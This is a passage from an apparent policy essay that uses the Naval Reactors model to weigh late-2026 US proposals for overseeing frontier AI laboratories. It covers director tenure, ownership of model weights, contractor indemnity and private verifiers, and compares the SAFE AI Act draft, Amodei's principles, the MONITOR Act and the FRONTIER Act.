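Congress could create an AI version of the naval director with a single law. The law could require technical experience, set an eight-year term, and give one person authority over the budget, the laboratories and the safety rules. American AI oversight had no such stability in late 2026. CAISSI had no permanent head, and the President could at any time dismiss the leader of the Super Intelligence Force, who was also in charge of the intelligence agencies.

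An eight-year term is long for a field that changes as quickly as AI. A director appointed in 2018 with up-to-date experience would have started four years before ChatGPT's release and would only now be leaving. That director could have kept up by studying and listening to younger engineers, but the experience that originally qualified them would have become less relevant every year. A shorter term, perhaps five years with one renewal, might be a better compromise.

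Choosing the director would also be awkward. Naval Reactors could promote someone from its own staff, but an AI project would probably have to recruit its first director from one of the laboratories. The director might own shares in a contractor or have friends among its managers. Selling the shares would remove the financial conflict of interest, but the director would still have the habits of thought learned at the laboratory.

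A joint international project would answer to more authorities than Naval Reactors, which answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Naval Reactors manages this because the two share one director. Two or three allied governments could do the same by jointly appointing one director and agreeing in advance who could dismiss that person. With ten governments, requiring unanimous agreement would make even a very bad director almost impossible to remove.

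The governments would also have to decide whose inspectors could see the most sensitive information and what to do if one government ordered a model's release and another forbade it. That dispute would be harder to settle than one between DOE and the Defense Department, which both answer to the same President. A treaty could name someone to decide, but each government might hesitate to give up control of a technology with military uses.

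### Ownership, fees and sales to the public

The government can dismiss the contractor at a nuclear site and keep almost everything else. An AI laboratory, however, owns its software and its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Unless the government had bought rights to them, it could lose the technology when it ended the contract. A threat to replace the company would then be weak, because the government would lose more than the company would.

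The government could buy the rights, or it could pay for new models on condition that it owned them. It could also require a separate subsidiary, as DOE does, with staff, computers and models that worked only for the project, which would give the subsidiary something close to a single mission. Westinghouse and General Electric ran naval laboratories while they also sold reactors to electricity companies, so the arrangement could work even if the parent company had a commercial business.

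In AI, the commercial business is much larger than the government work, and the two use nearly the same technology. The parent company would be tempted to keep its best researchers on products it could sell. It would also be hard to stop researchers from carrying useful ideas between the two. Hyperdimensional argues that nobody would build $100 billion data centres just to serve the hundred or so companies the US government might approve. If a government wanted the laboratories to stop selling to the public, it would have to replace a very large income, and customers would lose useful products.

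A fee like the one at Los Alamos can attract a company that brings few assets of its own, but it would be far too small for one that has spent billions developing its technology. A long contract with a fixed fee could still work for the subsidiary, where it would make staff less afraid to report faults.

AI contractors would probably also try to negotiate the same indemnity against public claims that nuclear contractors have. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the House, would do nearly the opposite by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Indemnity would make companies more willing to join a project, but it would remove one of their reasons to be careful. Naval Reactors could manage without that incentive because its engineers checked the work closely, but a new AI project could not count on being able to do that in its first several years.

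The project would also have to address laboratories that stayed outside it. No private company was building rival submarine reactors, but an AI laboratory without a government contract could train a dangerous model under looser rules. Amodei argued that one company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others operated safely. That is a good reason to regulate the whole industry, whether or not the government also contracts with some of the laboratories.

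### The SAFE AI Act draft and Amodei's plan

The two strongest proposals of late 2026 would put evaluators inside the laboratories but leave most engineering decisions to the companies. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released their outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. The outline included safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, and left states free to set stricter rules, according to Jacobs's office.

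As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also make companies keep a specified level of human oversight and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

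The draft therefore combines the two kinds of oversight. Writing the standards and deciding whether a model meets them is technical direction. But the company would still design the model, choose how to train it and correct its faults, and the government would exercise management oversight of those decisions. The clause on capability growth is less strict than it sounds, because CAISI would require companies to specify the bounds as well as obey them, and a weak agency might accept whatever numbers they proposed.

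In September, Amodei had called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His November essay set out principles for legislation, which Stanton described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would then test the model for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to each company's safety practices. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help improve later ones. The law would also moderate the whole industry's pace.

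This is mostly management oversight with a veto. The company would assess its own risks, and outsiders would examine its controls and test the model. The veto would be strong, because the government could block internal training as well as public releases. But nobody in government would have to approve the reward scheme or a monitor's design, and an official who blocked a training run would often rely on the company's description of it.

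The table sets these two plans beside the other main bills, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Who would examine the models | What the government could stop | Kind of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Release, and growth beyond set bounds | Management oversight with some technical direction |
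| Amodei's plan | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Training, internal use and release | Management oversight with a veto |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Any release without approval | Management oversight with a licence |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Dangerous models | Management oversight |

The last two bills would rely on private verifiers. Supporters argue that private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than a government agency could. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes the approach because a verifier that needs a developer's business has a reason to be lenient. Naval Reactors had a similar problem on its spent fuel project in Idaho, where it let the contractor explain its own cost overruns.

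Private auditors could still usefully check how a company is run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that they look beyond individual models to a developer's information security, internal use of AI and decisions about safety. It proposes levels of assurance, so that readers would know how much each audit could prove. It also calls for the number of qualified auditors to grow rapidly. They would come from the same small pool as the government's engineers.

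Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies the plan would regulate, which is a reason to read the plan carefully, though it would restrict Anthropic too. The company has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. It waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models, and it postponed its next training run from November to January to improve security and alignment. Nobody outside the company can hold it to those choices, and Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not a complete solution.

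The SAFE draft would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. Evaluators would need some of that time to learn the job, and a Naval Reactors engineer with 18 months' experience was usually still on trial. If Congress passed the bill, CAISI could hire evaluators on the first day and let them practise during the delay in laboratories that already accept outsiders.
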